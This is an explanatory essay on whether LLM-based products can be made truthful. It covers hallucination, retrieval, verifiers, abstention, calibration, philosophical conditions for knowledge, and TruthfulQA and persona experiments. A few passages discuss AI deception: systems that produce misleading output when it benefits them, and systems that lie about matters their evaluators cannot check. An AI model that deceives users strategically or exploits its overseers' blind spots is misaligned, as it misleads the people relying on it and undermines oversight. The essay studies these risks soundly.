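# Whether truthfulness can be engineered into systems built from language models

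## The parts of a language-model product and the argument from training

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and estimates what text is likely to come next. Products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are built around one, and people often ask them factual questions. Their answers read equally well whether they are right or wrong. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three popular models what "PGGB" stands for, and all three answered incorrectly: ChatGPT offered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek replied "Perfect Guard Group Buy". Researchers call such plausible, confidently stated falsehoods hallucinations.

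A truthful product is one that seldom asserts falsehoods. One familiar argument concludes that engineers cannot build such a product around a language model, because the model has learned to predict text and nothing in that task concerns truth. Judging this argument requires knowing what the parts of the product are and what each of them does.

### Tokens, prediction and the base model

Before a model processes a text, software splits the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters, including punctuation marks (Shanahan, 2022, *Talking About Large Language Models*). This splitting can cause errors. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), the preprint of the PGGB study, reports that DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 over ten trials when asked to count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK". Such a model receives the word as tokens, for example D/EEP/SEE/K,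 rather than as individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out intermediate steps, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one D.

The first and largest stage of training is next-token prediction. Developers run the model over an enormous collection of texts. At each position the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the token that really came next would have received a higher probability. The quantity that the procedure drives down is the cross-entropy:

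$$\mathcal{L}(\hat p)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\big[-\log \hat p(x)\big]=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\Big[-\sum_{t}\log \hat p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\Big]$$

Here *p* is the distribution from which the training texts come, *x* is one text, *x<sub>t</sub>* is its *t*-th token, and *p̂* is the model. Each token adds a penalty that grows as the probability the model gave to that token shrinks, and training lowers the average total penalty. With natural logarithms, the penalty is 0.69 for a token given probability 0.5, 4.6 for one given 0.01, and zero for one given 1.

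The formula has no term for whether *x* is true. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language companion to the preprint, likewise points out that no statement in the training text is labeled "true" or "false", and that the model learns only from examples of fluent language.

This first stage yields the base model. Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, strictly defines it as a function that takes a sequence of tokens and returns a probability distribution over the next one. The model can't produce a sentence by itself. Another program has to repeatedly draw a token from the distribution, add it to the sequence, and run the model again. Given "The first person to walk on the Moon was", this loop will probably produce "Neil Armstrong", and given "After the ring was destroyed, Frodo Baggins returned to", it will probably produce "the Shire".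 Shanahan uses these examples to show that the same computation produces both a fact about the world and a fact about a novel.

### From the base model to the product

A base model continues text, which is not the same as answering questions. Shanahan describes an early remedy in which the program places a short dialogue, hidden from the user, before the user's question. In the dialogue, a person questions a knowledgeable AI and gets correct replies, so the most likely continuation is another reply. A second loop then alternates between the user's messages and the model's.

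Developers now almost always put the base model through later training, also called post-training. In fine-tuning, they continue training on chosen examples, such as good conversations. In reinforcement learning, they reward whole outputs that human raters or automatic graders score highly. Accuracy is one of the aims. Kalai and colleagues say this stage should turn an autocomplete model into one that does not output confident falsehoods, except when a user asks for fiction.

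Developers may then build other components around the trained model. Retrieval finds documents outside the model and adds them to its input when it answers. Tools do specific tasks, such as arithmetic or running code. A verifier is any component that accepts or rejects a candidate answer. An abstention rule determines when the product declines to answer, for example by saying "I don't know". The deployed system is the model together with these components, and it is what users interact with. In everyday speech, people use "large language model" for both the core component and ChatGPT, which, as Shanahan notes, is an application built around that component.

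### One birthday, followed through the system

Suppose a user asks for the birthday of a little-known botanist who was born on 12 October. Models do get questions like this wrong. In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

A similar error has led to a legal dispute. In *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024), the privacy organisation noyb announced a complaint to the Austrian data protection authority on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT repeatedly got wrong. EU law requires personal data to be accurate. According to noyb, OpenAI refused to correct the date, saying that it could not, and that it could block the date only by blocking everything about the man. The case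 has since moved to a complaint-handling unit at the Irish regulator, and noyb's public record of it, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, still listed it as pending nineteen months after the filing.

The wrong date for the botanist could come from a false date in the training text, but a model can also produce it when every sentence in that text is true. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) gives the example of a model trained on "Leila owns a car" and "Max owns a cat", which may assign a fairly high probability to "Leila owns a cat". In the same way, thousands of true sentences about other people's birthdays establish that a date follows "was born on". If the botanist's own date is missing, nothing in those sentences favours 12 October over any other date. Assuming that birthdays fall evenly over the year, the model then minimises its average penalty by giving each date a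 probability of about 1/365, which makes the penalty for the date ln 365, or about 5.9.

The flat distribution fairly reflects the missing information and is not itself a wrong answer. The wrong answer appears when the loop draws one date from it, say 15 June, and the reader has no sign that 364 others were just as likely.

Later training is the first place where developers can stop this. They can reward "I don't know" on questions of this kind until it becomes the most likely reply. They can also reward guessing without meaning to. OpenAI points out that on a test that counts only correct answers, a guessed birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of earning the point, while "I don't know" has none.

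Retrieval works differently because it can supply the missing fact. If the botanist's university has a page with her date of birth, a search can give the model that page, and copying a date is much easier than recalling one. But retrieval can also introduce new errors, since the page may be wrong or about someone else with the same name, or the model may misread it. Retrieval also can't supply the date if nobody has published it. Kalai and colleagues count unlisted birthdays among the questions that stay unanswerable even with web search.

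A verifier could compare the draft answer with the page and reject any date that does not appear there. Where there is no page, a cruder check is to compare two answers from the same model. Kalai and colleagues had a model produce two independent responses to a question, then used the same model to check whether they were consistent. If they were, the system gave the first response; if not, it abstained. In a test of four commercial models on 4,326 factual questions, this reduced wrong answers on every model but also withheld some right ones.

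The botanist example shows that comparing a model's responses with each other can catch scattered errors but misses repeated ones. Without the check, a model that picks a date uniformly at random is wrong 364 times in 365, or 99.7% of the time. With it, a wrong date gets through only if both draws land on the same wrong day, which happens with probability 364/365², or about 0.27%, assuming the model judges consistency without mistakes. But if the model produces 1 January 30% of the time, two draws agree on that date in 9% of cases, about thirty times as often. Two responses that rely on the same mistaken web page will nearly always agree.

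The last part is the abstention rule, which determines what the product does when the search finds nothing or the check fails. The product can report that it has no reliable date, or it can send the draft anyway. In the first case, the user learns nothing about the botanist but is not misled.

### The argument from training

With the parts in view, the case against truthful products can be put in four premises and a conclusion:

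1. Developers train the base model only to predict text.
2. A model that has learned only to predict text is not sensitive to truth.
3. Later training does not change this.
4. A product inherits the insensitivity of the model inside it.

Therefore no product built on a language model can be truthful.

"Sensitive to truth" here means, roughly, that the outputs would have been different if the facts had been different. The argument needs all four premises. The third extends it beyond base models, which few people use directly, and the fourth extends it from the model to the deployed system.

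This form of the argument is a reconstruction, and the writers who supply its premises do not all accept the conclusion. The first two premises have early, rather cautious versions in two papers from 2021. *TruthfulQA*, a set of test questions that tempt models to repeat common human errors, said that its baseline models scored low because they "do not directly learn to be truthful". *Truthful AI* called systems from language modelling "somewhat" truthful by default. It also offered an argument, which it labelled speculative, that language modelling without modifications is unlikely to produce truthful systems. Both papers discussed models of GPT-3's generation, and *Truthful AI* plainly leaves open the possibility that modified language modelling could produce truthful systems.

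Shanahan states the second premise much more firmly. He wrote in 2022 that whatever mechanisms a bare model uses "cannot in themselves be sensitive to the truth" of its predictions. He also comes close to the third premise. He says that fine-tuning leaves a model of the distribution of tokens in human language, slightly skewed towards what raters approve of, though he grants that it can improve factual accuracy. But he does not hold the fourth. He argues that criteria of truth make sense only for the system as a whole, and that a system that regularly consulted a trustworthy source and updated its model accordingly would be a more serious candidate for having beliefs than the model alone. In the 2024 note, he also rejected the interpretation of his earlier paper as claiming that a chatbot is "just" a next-token predictor.

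Among popular sources, Scientific American's opinion article *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes* comes closest to making the whole argument. It acknowledges that human trainers refine the outputs and that companies add restrictions, but holds that token-by-token prediction underlies all of the technology and that "nothing about the process checks whether the text is true". It criticizes ChatGPT, the product, throughout, and gives no separate argument for extending claims about the model to the system. noyb quoted OpenAI's description of ChatGPT as predicting the next most likely words, and drew the weaker conclusion that there is currently no way to guarantee correct information. That claim is about guarantees in 2024, and a product without a guarantee could still seldom be wrong.

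### The rival thesis, and two meanings of "can be engineered"

The opposing view is that system-level mechanisms can make outputs track the truth under specific conditions. Retrieval helps if the sources are good and the answer follows them. A verifier helps if it rejects most wrong answers, including those the model tends to repeat. Abstention helps if the questions the system declines are mainly those it would have got wrong.

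Kalai and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, defend a view of this kind, arguing that hallucinations are inevitable "only for base models". Their example is a system that combines a database of questions and answers with a calculator and says "I don't know" to everything else. It can give the chemical symbol for gold and the sum of 3 and 8, and it never hallucinates as long as the database is correct. But it would also say "I don't know" to nearly every question that people bring to a chatbot, including the one about the botanist's birthday. The example therefore proves that a system can avoid falsehood, but it doesn't establish how many questions such a system can answer.

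It also shows that the word "engineered" is ambiguous. Engineering truthfulness may mean building a system that never asserts anything false, or one that is wrong rarely enough for some stated use, and a result about the first can be mistaken for a result about the second. In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) prove a result about each. For some ways of fixing which answers are acceptable, every computable language model gives unacceptable answers on infinitely many inputs, whatever its design and training data. But with enough good data, a suitable training method and prior knowledge of how long inputs tend to be, the probability of such an answer can be made as small as one likes.

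The two halves are compatible because an infinite set of inputs can have a very low probability. A system that failed on every question longer than a million characters, and on no others, would fail on infinitely many questions. But if only one in ten million of the questions users sent were that long, its error rate would be one in ten million. Suzuki and colleagues conclude that data and algorithms, not the impossibility theorem, explain failures in practice. Their positive theorem shows that a low error rate is possible in principle, but not that any product has reached one.

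The claim that a system is never false requires a proof covering every input the system accepts, and one wrong birthday refutes it. The weaker claim, that it is rarely false, requires a stated use, a tolerable error rate, and a measurement on questions typical of that use. If a system answers 3,000 such questions, drawn at random, without an error, we can be 95% confident that its error rate on questions of that kind is below about 0.1%, because a system with exactly that rate would get through all 3,000 only 5% of the time. The test doesn't establish an error rate for other kinds of question. The tolerable rate also varies with the harm an error would do. Kalai and colleagues remark that an invented expansion of an acronym does less harm than an invented capacity limit for an elevator.

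## Truthfulness, honesty, calibration and tracking the truth

The error rate on a test of 3,000 questions depends on what the testers count as an error and which replies they include. These choices can change which of two products ranks higher.

### Coverage and the error rate among answers

Suppose a system receives 100 questions, answers 80 and declines 20. It gets 76 of its answers right. Its coverage, the share of questions it answers, is 80%. Its error rate among answers is 4 in 80, or 5%. A second system answers all 100 questions and gets 80 right.

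| | First system | Second system |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 80 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Right answers | 76 | 80 |
| Wrong answers | 4 | 20 |
| Coverage | 80% | 100% |
| Error rate among answers | 5% | 20% |
| Accuracy over all questions | 76% | 80% |

Accuracy here is the share of all questions that a system answers correctly, so an abstention lowers it as much as a mistake does. It equals coverage multiplied by one minus the error rate among answers (0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76). The second system is more accurate by this measure, although it makes five times as many false statements.

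*Truthful AI* warns that scoring a system by the share of its claims that are false rewards it for adding obvious truths. If a reply gives the wrong birthday for the botanist and then adds nine correct facts about June, only one claim in ten is false, but the user still has the wrong date. Scoring each question once, by what the reply tells the user about it, removes the reward for padding.

### Truthfulness and honesty

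*Truthful AI* separates three properties that everyday speech runs together. For every statement *S*:

$$\begin{aligned}\text{Truthful:}\quad & \text{states}(S)\Rightarrow \text{true}(S)\\ \text{Honest:}\quad & \text{states}(S)\Rightarrow \text{believes}(S)\\ \text{Undeluded:}\quad & \text{believes}(S)\Rightarrow \text{true}(S)\end{aligned}$$

An honest speaker whose beliefs are all true is therefore truthful, but honesty alone doesn't guarantee that what a speaker says is true. Suppose a botanist was born on 12 October, but a system believes the birthday is 15 June. The system is honest if it answers 15 June, although the answer is false. If it answers 12 October because the user seems to want that date, it is being dishonest even though the answer is true. The formulas describe ideals. In practice, the paper calls a system truthful if it rarely states falsehoods, but reserves "honest" for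 complete honesty, which it suggests may be achievable.

The paper proposes judging AI systems by truthfulness, mainly because it is hard to find out what a system believes, or whether it believes anything. A developer could escape an honesty rule by building a system too opaque for anyone to identify its beliefs. Training that rewards both honesty and some convenient falsehood could also produce a system that believes the falsehood. The paper calls this strategic delusion. A product can also mislead people even if no part of it is dishonest. The paper compares this to a company spokesperson who sincerely repeats what her colleagues know to be false. Something similar happens when a product's search component finds the botanist's page but the model never receives it.

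Jones and Bergen (2024) point out in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* that leaving beliefs and intentions out of the definition can erase the difference between haphazard falsehoods, such as hallucinations, and falsehoods that a system produces because some reward or instruction favours them. Systems that produce these two kinds of falsehood can have the same error rate on a test but behave quite differently once the incentives change. Jones and Bergen call deception strategic when a system can produce true output if instructed or rewarded for it, but produces misleading output when that is to its advantage. A tester can check for this by changing the instructions, without knowing what the system believes or intends. In a footnote, *Truthful AI* similarly defines an AI "lie" as a statement that, across many slightly different situations, varies with what benefits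 the speaker and hardly at all with the facts.

All of this concerns what the paper calls narrow truthfulness, which means avoiding false statements. Broad truthfulness also requires a system to be informative, to be open about the limits of its knowledge, and to avoid misleading people with true statements. For example, if a customer asks whether a hat blocks ultraviolet light, a sales system could truthfully reply that it blocks UVB without mentioning that it lets UVA through, and the customer may still get burnt.

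### Negligent falsehoods, and who decides

Even the narrow rule is hard to enforce, because often nobody knows for certain which statements are false. *Truthful AI* therefore proposes a standard against negligent falsehoods, which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false, where an AI system could feasibly have recognised this. Negligence depends on the information the system had or should have had, what AI at the time can understand, and how strict the field is, but not on the system's reasons for making the statement.

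In the botanist example, a wrong date is negligent if the right one was on a page the system could easily have opened. A date chosen at random is also negligent, even if the real one was never published, because the system could have detected that it had no evidence. Copying a misprint from a source that had proved reliable is not negligent.

The paper suggests establishing what was feasible by putting other AI systems in the same position. A sales system might claim that its hats block almost all ultraviolet light when they block only UVB. The claim would be negligent if nearly every comparable system gave a more accurate answer or said it didn't know. The paper concedes that this test fails if all the systems in a field have the same incentives and make the same false claim. Evaluators could then train their own benchmark systems, at some expense.

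One objection to such a standard is that training a system against evaluators' verdicts selects for statements that evaluators accept, which are the true ones only where the evaluators are right. *Truthful AI* recognises that when a system understands a topic better than its evaluators do, they must either penalise claims they can't check, and lose the benefit of those claims, or accept them and let the system lie. False statements may also be the wrong target. Users care about whether they end up misled, and a system with a motive to mislead can do it by emphasis, by omission or with a story. Ruling out explicit falsehoods might even make things worse, if people came to trust such a system more while it misled them in these other ways.

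The paper's answer is that users can ask follow-up questions, such as whether a day of independent research would change their minds. A truthful system would then have to say that it had left something out. This helps users who think to ask, but only if the system can predict the answer and evaluators can judge it.

The objection is weak for plain factual questions with a public record, where the verdict rarely differs from the truth, but it is considerably stronger for systems built to persuade.

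*Truthful AI* also warns that its proposed body for ruling on truth could be captured and used for propaganda or censorship. Politicians might appoint sympathetic judges, and if those judges' verdicts became precedents or training data for AI judges, early errors could last for decades. Even without bad intent, accepted opinion could become harder to challenge. The paper suggests letting systems express dissenting views if they flag them as such, basing verdicts on evidence instead of precedent, and dividing the work among several bodies or giving it to a decentralised one. It also notes that having more bodies raises the chance that someone captures one of them.

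### Calibration and faithfulness to a source

Calibration compares confidence with results. A system is calibrated if, among the statements to which it gives probability *p*, a share *p* turn out true:

$$\Pr(\text{correct}\mid \text{confidence}=p)=p$$

If a system is calibrated, about 80 of every 100 answers it gives at 80% confidence should be right. A calibrated system can still be wrong often. If it answers whenever it is at least 60% sure, without stating its confidence, up to 40% of its answers may be false. Calibration also doesn't require any insight into the particular case. In a city where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecast doesn't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. Assigning a probability of 1/365 to each of the botanist's possible birthdays is calibrated but unhelpful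 in the same way. Calibration still matters because a system needs some usable signal of its own uncertainty to abstain when it should, and because a measure of miscalibration appears in the theorems linking predictive training to error.

An answer is faithful if the source document supports everything the answer states, and honest if it states only what the system believes. A faithful or honest answer can still be false if the document or the beliefs are wrong.

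### Sensitivity and safety

A low error rate describes answers already given, and leaves open whether they were right for a reason that will hold next time. Philosophers face the same gap when they ask what knowledge adds to true belief, since a belief can be true by luck. Robert Nozick's solution was that a person who knows something must track the truth. His best-known condition, sensitivity, requires that if *p* were false, the person would not believe *p* by the same method *M*:

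$$\neg p \;\Box\!\!\rightarrow\; \neg B_M(p)$$

The boxed arrow means "if this were so, that would be so". To evaluate it, one imagines a situation where *p* is false but which is otherwise as close as possible to the real one, and asks what the person would believe there. Kaminash explains in *When Sensitivity Conflicts with Closure* that Nozick also required that the person would believe *p* if *p* were true and they used *M*. Becker and Black, introducing a volume on sensitivity, describe the underlying idea as a capacity to discriminate.

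These conditions concern belief, but they also apply to a product if "believes" is replaced with "outputs". Nozick (1981) observed that a belief is connected to its fact through intermediate links. For the botanist, the links might be an entry in a birth register, the university's page, a search result and the reply. If she had been born on 13 October, the register would have shown that date, and so would the reply, provided each later link passed the date on correctly. When a product samples its outputs, the reply can depend on the fact to a greater or lesser degree. A model that spreads its probability evenly over the days of the year outputs "12 October" with probability 1/365, whether or not that is her birthday. A model that copies an accurate page outputs "12 October" nearly always if that is her birthday and hardly ever if it is not.

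Most epistemologists now reject sensitivity as a requirement on knowledge, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge*. The requirement implies that George can know that he has hands but not that he isn't the handless victim of a deceiving demon, because a victim would also deny being one. Retrieval has a similar limit. A system that can consult only one document collection can be sensitive to the botanist's birthday but not to whether someone has forged the whole collection. This is a reason to check the sources separately, but sensitivity to individual facts is no less useful because of it.

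The main successor is safety, which Ernest Sosa, Duncan Pritchard and Timothy Williamson defend in different versions. Safety starts from the belief instead of the fact. A belief is safe if the person could not easily have held it falsely. In Sosa's version, the belief must be true in every nearby situation where the person holds it by the same method. Pritchard's version allows a few nearby situations where it is false, as long as they are not very close.

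The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* uses a case of Alvin Goldman's to distinguish sensitivity from safety. Mary believes her temperature is 38°C because an unreliable thermometer happens to show it correctly. In the nearest situation where her temperature is different, her son distracts her and she forms no belief, so her actual belief counts as sensitive. But in another nearby situation she reads a wrong temperature and believes it, so her belief is not safe. Safety is the more practical requirement for a product, since users mostly want to know whether an answer like the one they got could easily have been wrong. The condition's weakness is that nobody has defined "nearby" precisely.

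### Mathematics and the reliability of a method

Sensitivity is no use as a test for mathematical statements. The statement 42 × 17 = 714 could not have been false, so we cannot check what a system would output if it were. On the usual reading, a conditional whose "if" clause is impossible is automatically true, so a program that prints "714" in response to every input passes. Nozick admitted that sensitivity could not cover necessary truths. Sosa's version of safety has the same problem, because a belief in a necessary truth is not false in any situation.

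Even when a belief could not have been false, the method that produced it can be judged by the other beliefs it produces. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who tosses a coin to decide whether to believe that 42 × 17 = 714 or that 32 ÷ 0.67 = 40. If the coin picks the first, the belief is necessarily true, but the same toss could easily have produced the second, which is false. Pritchard and Williamson count such errors against the method. A product can be tested in a similar way by changing the question. Given 42 × 18, a working calculator returns 756, while a program that always prints "714" gets the answer wrong.

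In *What Is Justified Belief?*, Goldman (1979) had already argued that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs, a theory called process reliabilism. He gives the example of Nelson, who believes a complex mathematical truth through confused reasoning. Nelson's belief can't be false, but it isn't justified, because confused reasoning usually leads to error. Goldman doesn't require the process to be perfectly reliable or specify how reliable it must be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) puts the necessary share of true beliefs well above one half.

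"Tends to" can refer to how often the process has been right, or to how often it would be right in realistic circumstances that haven't occurred. Buyers of a product need the second, but a benchmark score measures only the first. The two rates diverge when circumstances change, for instance when a developer replaces the model or a source stops updating its pages.

### Five hard cases

Bertrand Russell described a person who looks at a clock at noon and correctly concludes that it is noon, unaware that the clock stopped twelve hours earlier. The clock has an error rate of zero if it is tested only at noon, but it is right for just 2 of the 1,440 minutes in a day, or about 0.14% of the time. It fails sensitivity because it would still show noon at ten past twelve, and it fails safety because the person could easily have looked a little earlier and been wrong. Similarly, a model that gives 1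 January as everyone's birthday is right about anyone born on that day.

A system that always abstains never states a falsehood, so it satisfies the formulas for truthfulness and honesty. Its coverage is zero, and its error rate among answers is undefined (0/0). *Truthful AI* notes this loophole and calls for a system that states only truths and would state any truth it was asked about. Logicians call the corresponding properties of a proof system soundness and completeness. The silent system also fails Nozick's companion condition, because it doesn't output *p* even when *p* is true.

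Suppose an encyclopaedia prints the botanist's birthday as 21 October, with the digits reversed, and a system copies it exactly. The answer is faithful to the encyclopaedia but false, because this entry no longer depends on the actual date. In Goldman's account, such copying is conditionally reliable, which means that its outputs are mostly true when its inputs are. Memory and reasoning are conditionally reliable too, and nobody blames good reasoning for a false premise. But the user still has a wrong date, so the answer should count as an error.

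Easy questions can hide two faults. The first is poor reliability on harder questions. Suppose a product is right on 99% of common questions and 60% of obscure ones. On a test with 95 common questions in every 100, its error rate is about 3%, yet a user who asks only obscure questions gets a wrong answer 40% of the time. Philosophers call this the generality problem, and Conee and Feldman pressed it against Goldman's theory in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*. Any answer comes from a process that one can describe broadly or narrowly, and each description has its own reliability. A workable but partial answer for products is to describe the process by the questions users will actually ask. The second fault is worse, because the product's answers may not depend on anything. If the right answer to 95 of 100 test questions is "yes", a program that always prints "yes" has a 5% error rate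 at full coverage. It matches the first system in the table on errors and beats it on coverage.

The last case is a question on which experts disagree, such as whether minimum wages reduce employment, so testers may have no agreed answer to mark against. *Truthful AI* would count a flat assertion either way as negligent, but permit a suitably tentative one. A system can also answer a related question that is checkable, such as what surveys of economists have found. Adding a probability does not make an answer tentative, because saying that a disputed claim is exactly 72% likely is itself a confident claim.

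This policy would let a system suggest that the Earth is flat, provided it added that nearly all scientists disagree, and could bury useful answers under caveats. The alternative is also risky, as *Truth Machines* (2023) found with InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT, which blended conflicting claims into smooth, confident statements. Jones and Bergen add that any working notion of what is true remains provisional and may reflect researchers' biases. That is a reason to report results on disputed questions separately, but it gives little reason to doubt that simple facts, such as a person's birthday, can be judged right or wrong.

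A standard that handles these cases must require that a system answer a useful share of questions, that few of its answers be wrong, and that the error rate be low because the answers depend on the facts. Testers can count errors and abstentions. To test for dependence, they have to change something, such as the date on a copy of the botanist's page from 12 October to 13 October, and see whether the answer changes. If it does, the answer depends on the page. Whether the page depends on the day she was born is determined by how the university got the date, and testers can't learn that by experimenting on the product.

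## Whether learning to predict text leaves a model blind to truth

The second premise of the argument from training is that a base model is not sensitive to truth because it has learned only to predict text. One way to test this premise is to work out what the prediction task rewards. Another is to examine what trained models output and the computations that produce it.

### The case for blindness

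Shanahan illustrates the premise with the question of which country lies south of Rwanda. He argues that a model that replies "Burundi" has only modelled which word is likely to follow the question in human writing. He calls it a category mistake to treat this as knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. The model cannot check its words against any outside reality, or apply other tests such as agreement with other speakers. He considers the objection that training might have produced internal mechanisms that could properly be called "knowledge" or "belief", but answers that the bare model makes no judgements, whatever its mechanisms are. He grants that it contains knowledge in the way an encyclopaedia does.

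Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) make a related argument in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. Training is token prediction from start to finish, so if a model has any beliefs, they are about statistical correlations between tokens. Developers can train the same kind of network on images, brain scans or protein data, and in every case it operates only on numbers. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that nothing in the network encodes whether those numbers stand for words or for amino acids. They conclude that the outputs are strictly meaningless, because meaning requires intentions that the model lacks. They still accept that people can get true beliefs, and even knowledge, from these outputs, so they are not arguing that a product can't be truthful.

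Shanahan compares a bare model to an encyclopaedia. A printed encyclopaedia can't check its entries and makes no judgements, but a good one would have named a different southern neighbour if the border had run elsewhere, because its writers consulted maps. A base model can depend on the facts in the same indirect way, through the people who wrote its training texts. This dependence ends when training ends, so if a country moves its capital tomorrow, the model will go on naming the old one. Shanahan is right that a bare model can't check its output against the world, but the premise also requires that the output not depend on the facts even through the texts. That is false for plain facts that most writers get right.

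It is still unclear whether the model does more than reproduce what people commonly write. If it doesn't, it will repeat the mistakes most writers make as well as what they get right.

### The task and the means of doing it

The argument that a model trained to predict tokens can learn only about tokens assumes that a training task determines how a system performs it. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that a model trained to predict the next word could still represent the world. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) similarly argue in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* that in many contexts we should expect systems to track the truth because doing so serves some other goal.

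Arithmetic is a simple case. In most texts, 152,643 follows "1241 × 123 =". A model could memorise such products, but there are 8.1 million ways to multiply a four-digit number by a three-digit one, and most of them probably appear in no text. A model that can multiply will predict all of them well. The training objective isn't specific to multiplication, but it favours a model that multiplies over one that doesn't. The training procedure may not find such a model, however. *TruthfulQA* reports that GPT-3 answered this question with 14812.

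Recognising falsehoods can also help a model predict text. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) starts from the hypothesis that true statements tend to appear together, as do false ones. For example, a text that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to add that the Earth is flat. A model that recognises the first claim as false can therefore predict the second one better.

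They calculate the benefit for a simple artificial language. Every text contains two statements, each pairing a subject with an attribute, such as France's capital with Paris. With probability ρ both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random. Suppose a model has memorised the correct attributes and has to predict the second one. If it ignores the first statement, it should give the correct attribute a probability of about ρ and spread the rest over all the others. If it uses the first statement to work out which kind of text it is in, it can be nearly certain in the truthful texts and spread its probability evenly in the random ones. When the number of possible attributes is very large, this reduces the average penalty by

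$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ignore}}-\mathcal{L}_{\text{use}}=-\rho\ln\rho-(1-\rho)\ln(1-\rho)$$

The saving is 0.69 if half the texts are truthful, 0.50 if 80% are, and only 0.056 if 99% are.

Ravfogel and colleagues then trained small networks on such texts, without labelling any text as true or false. The networks first memorised the facts and then, over a longer period, developed internal states that let a simple classifier separate true texts from false ones. In the simplest version, the network retrieves the attribute it has learned for the subject and compares it with the attribute in the text. If the two match, they largely cancel out, and a later step turns the smaller remainder into a more confident prediction of the next attribute.

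So training on prediction alone can produce a signal that separates true statements from false ones. But "true" in this experiment means "most frequent in the training data", so the network could not distinguish a truth from a widespread error. There is also little evidence that real text has the required pattern. In a collection of news articles, annotators marked 2.09% of event mentions as certainly false. Two mentions from the same article were both marked this way 0.09% of the time, about twice the rate expected by chance. But these labels concern whether an event happened, and an article can truthfully report that a meeting did not take place, so the result does not show that falsehoods cluster together.

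### Falsehoods that people repeat

*TruthfulQA* contains 817 questions written to elicit common human errors, across 38 categories including health, law and conspiracy theories. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model gave a true but uninformative reply about glass, while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck.

The best model in the 2021 study, the largest GPT-3 with instructions that encouraged truthful answers, was truthful on 58% of the questions. A person with internet access was truthful on 94% of a sample of 250. The test counts "no comment" as truthful, and only 21% of the model's answers were both true and informative, compared with 87% of the person's. Larger models were generally less truthful. In one family, the largest was 17% less truthful than a model a sixtieth of its size. The paper's explanation was that larger models learn the training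 text better, including its errors. It called false answers that are likely in the training text "imitative falsehoods".

If this is right, better prediction makes a model more accurate at multiplication but less accurate about mirrors. In choosing 437 of the questions, the researchers discarded candidate questions that the largest GPT-3 consistently got right, so the 58% does not estimate accuracy on ordinary questions.

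*Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) cites follow-up work from 2022 in which truthfulness fell with size at first but rose again in still larger models. Small models can still do badly. *Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) tested five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on a multiple-choice version. The answer to which each model gave the highest probability was right on 29% to 40% of the questions.

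A high score now would be weaker evidence than it was in 2021. The questions have been public since then, so newer models may have trained on them. Many of the questions also contain a false assumption, as Joshi and colleagues point out, and "no" is often the right answer. A model can therefore improve its score by learning to contradict the question.

### Reliable and unreliable writers

Joshi and colleagues wanted to explain how a model could do better than repeat the most common claim. They suggest that reliable sources resemble one another, for example in writing formally and agreeing on certain facts, and they call such a cluster of similar writers a persona. To predict their text well, a model has to infer from the context what kind of writer produced it and continue in the same way. On this hypothesis, a model can give a true answer that is rare in its training text if the context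 points to a truthful persona.

Their first test used Alpaca, a small model trained to follow instructions. They trained a simple classifier to predict whether Alpaca's answer to a TruthfulQA question would be truthful, using the model's internal state after it had read the question but before it began to answer. The classifier scored about 65% on F1, a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms. This is better than guessing but far from reliable.

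They then fine-tuned Alpaca on true answers to 80% of the TruthfulQA questions and tested it on the rest. For comparison, they fine-tuned other copies on false answers and on two ordinary question sets. They also tested all the copies on 83 questions about misconceptions from a different collection. The table gives the percentage of truthful answers.

| Fine-tuning | TruthfulQA, automatic grader | TruthfulQA, human graders | Other misconceptions, human graders |
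|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 32% | 54% |
| True answers | 74% | 58% | 59% |
| False answers | 10% | 7% | 31% |
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 24% | 15% | 45% |
| Search questions (MS MARCO) | 38% | 21% | 49% |

The training and test questions had no facts in common. Learning that blood type doesn't affect personality, for example, doesn't help a model judge whether one cold day disproves global warming. Joshi and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning moved the model as a whole towards a truthful persona. However, some of the gain on TruthfulQA could come from learning to say "no". On the other misconceptions, the rise from 54% to 59% is well within the margin of error of about ten points either way, but the fall to 31% is not. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a model can switch to a generally untruthful persona than that it can switch to a truthful one.

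Alpaca had been through later training, so these results are weak evidence about the effects of prediction on its own. To study prediction alone, Joshi and colleagues trained small networks from scratch to predict equations. They invented operators, each with a correct and an incorrect meaning. For example, if an operator's correct meaning was addition and its incorrect meaning was subtraction, applying it to 3 and 2 gave either 5 or 1. Each equation began with the name of an "agent", and agents differed in how often they used the correct meanings.

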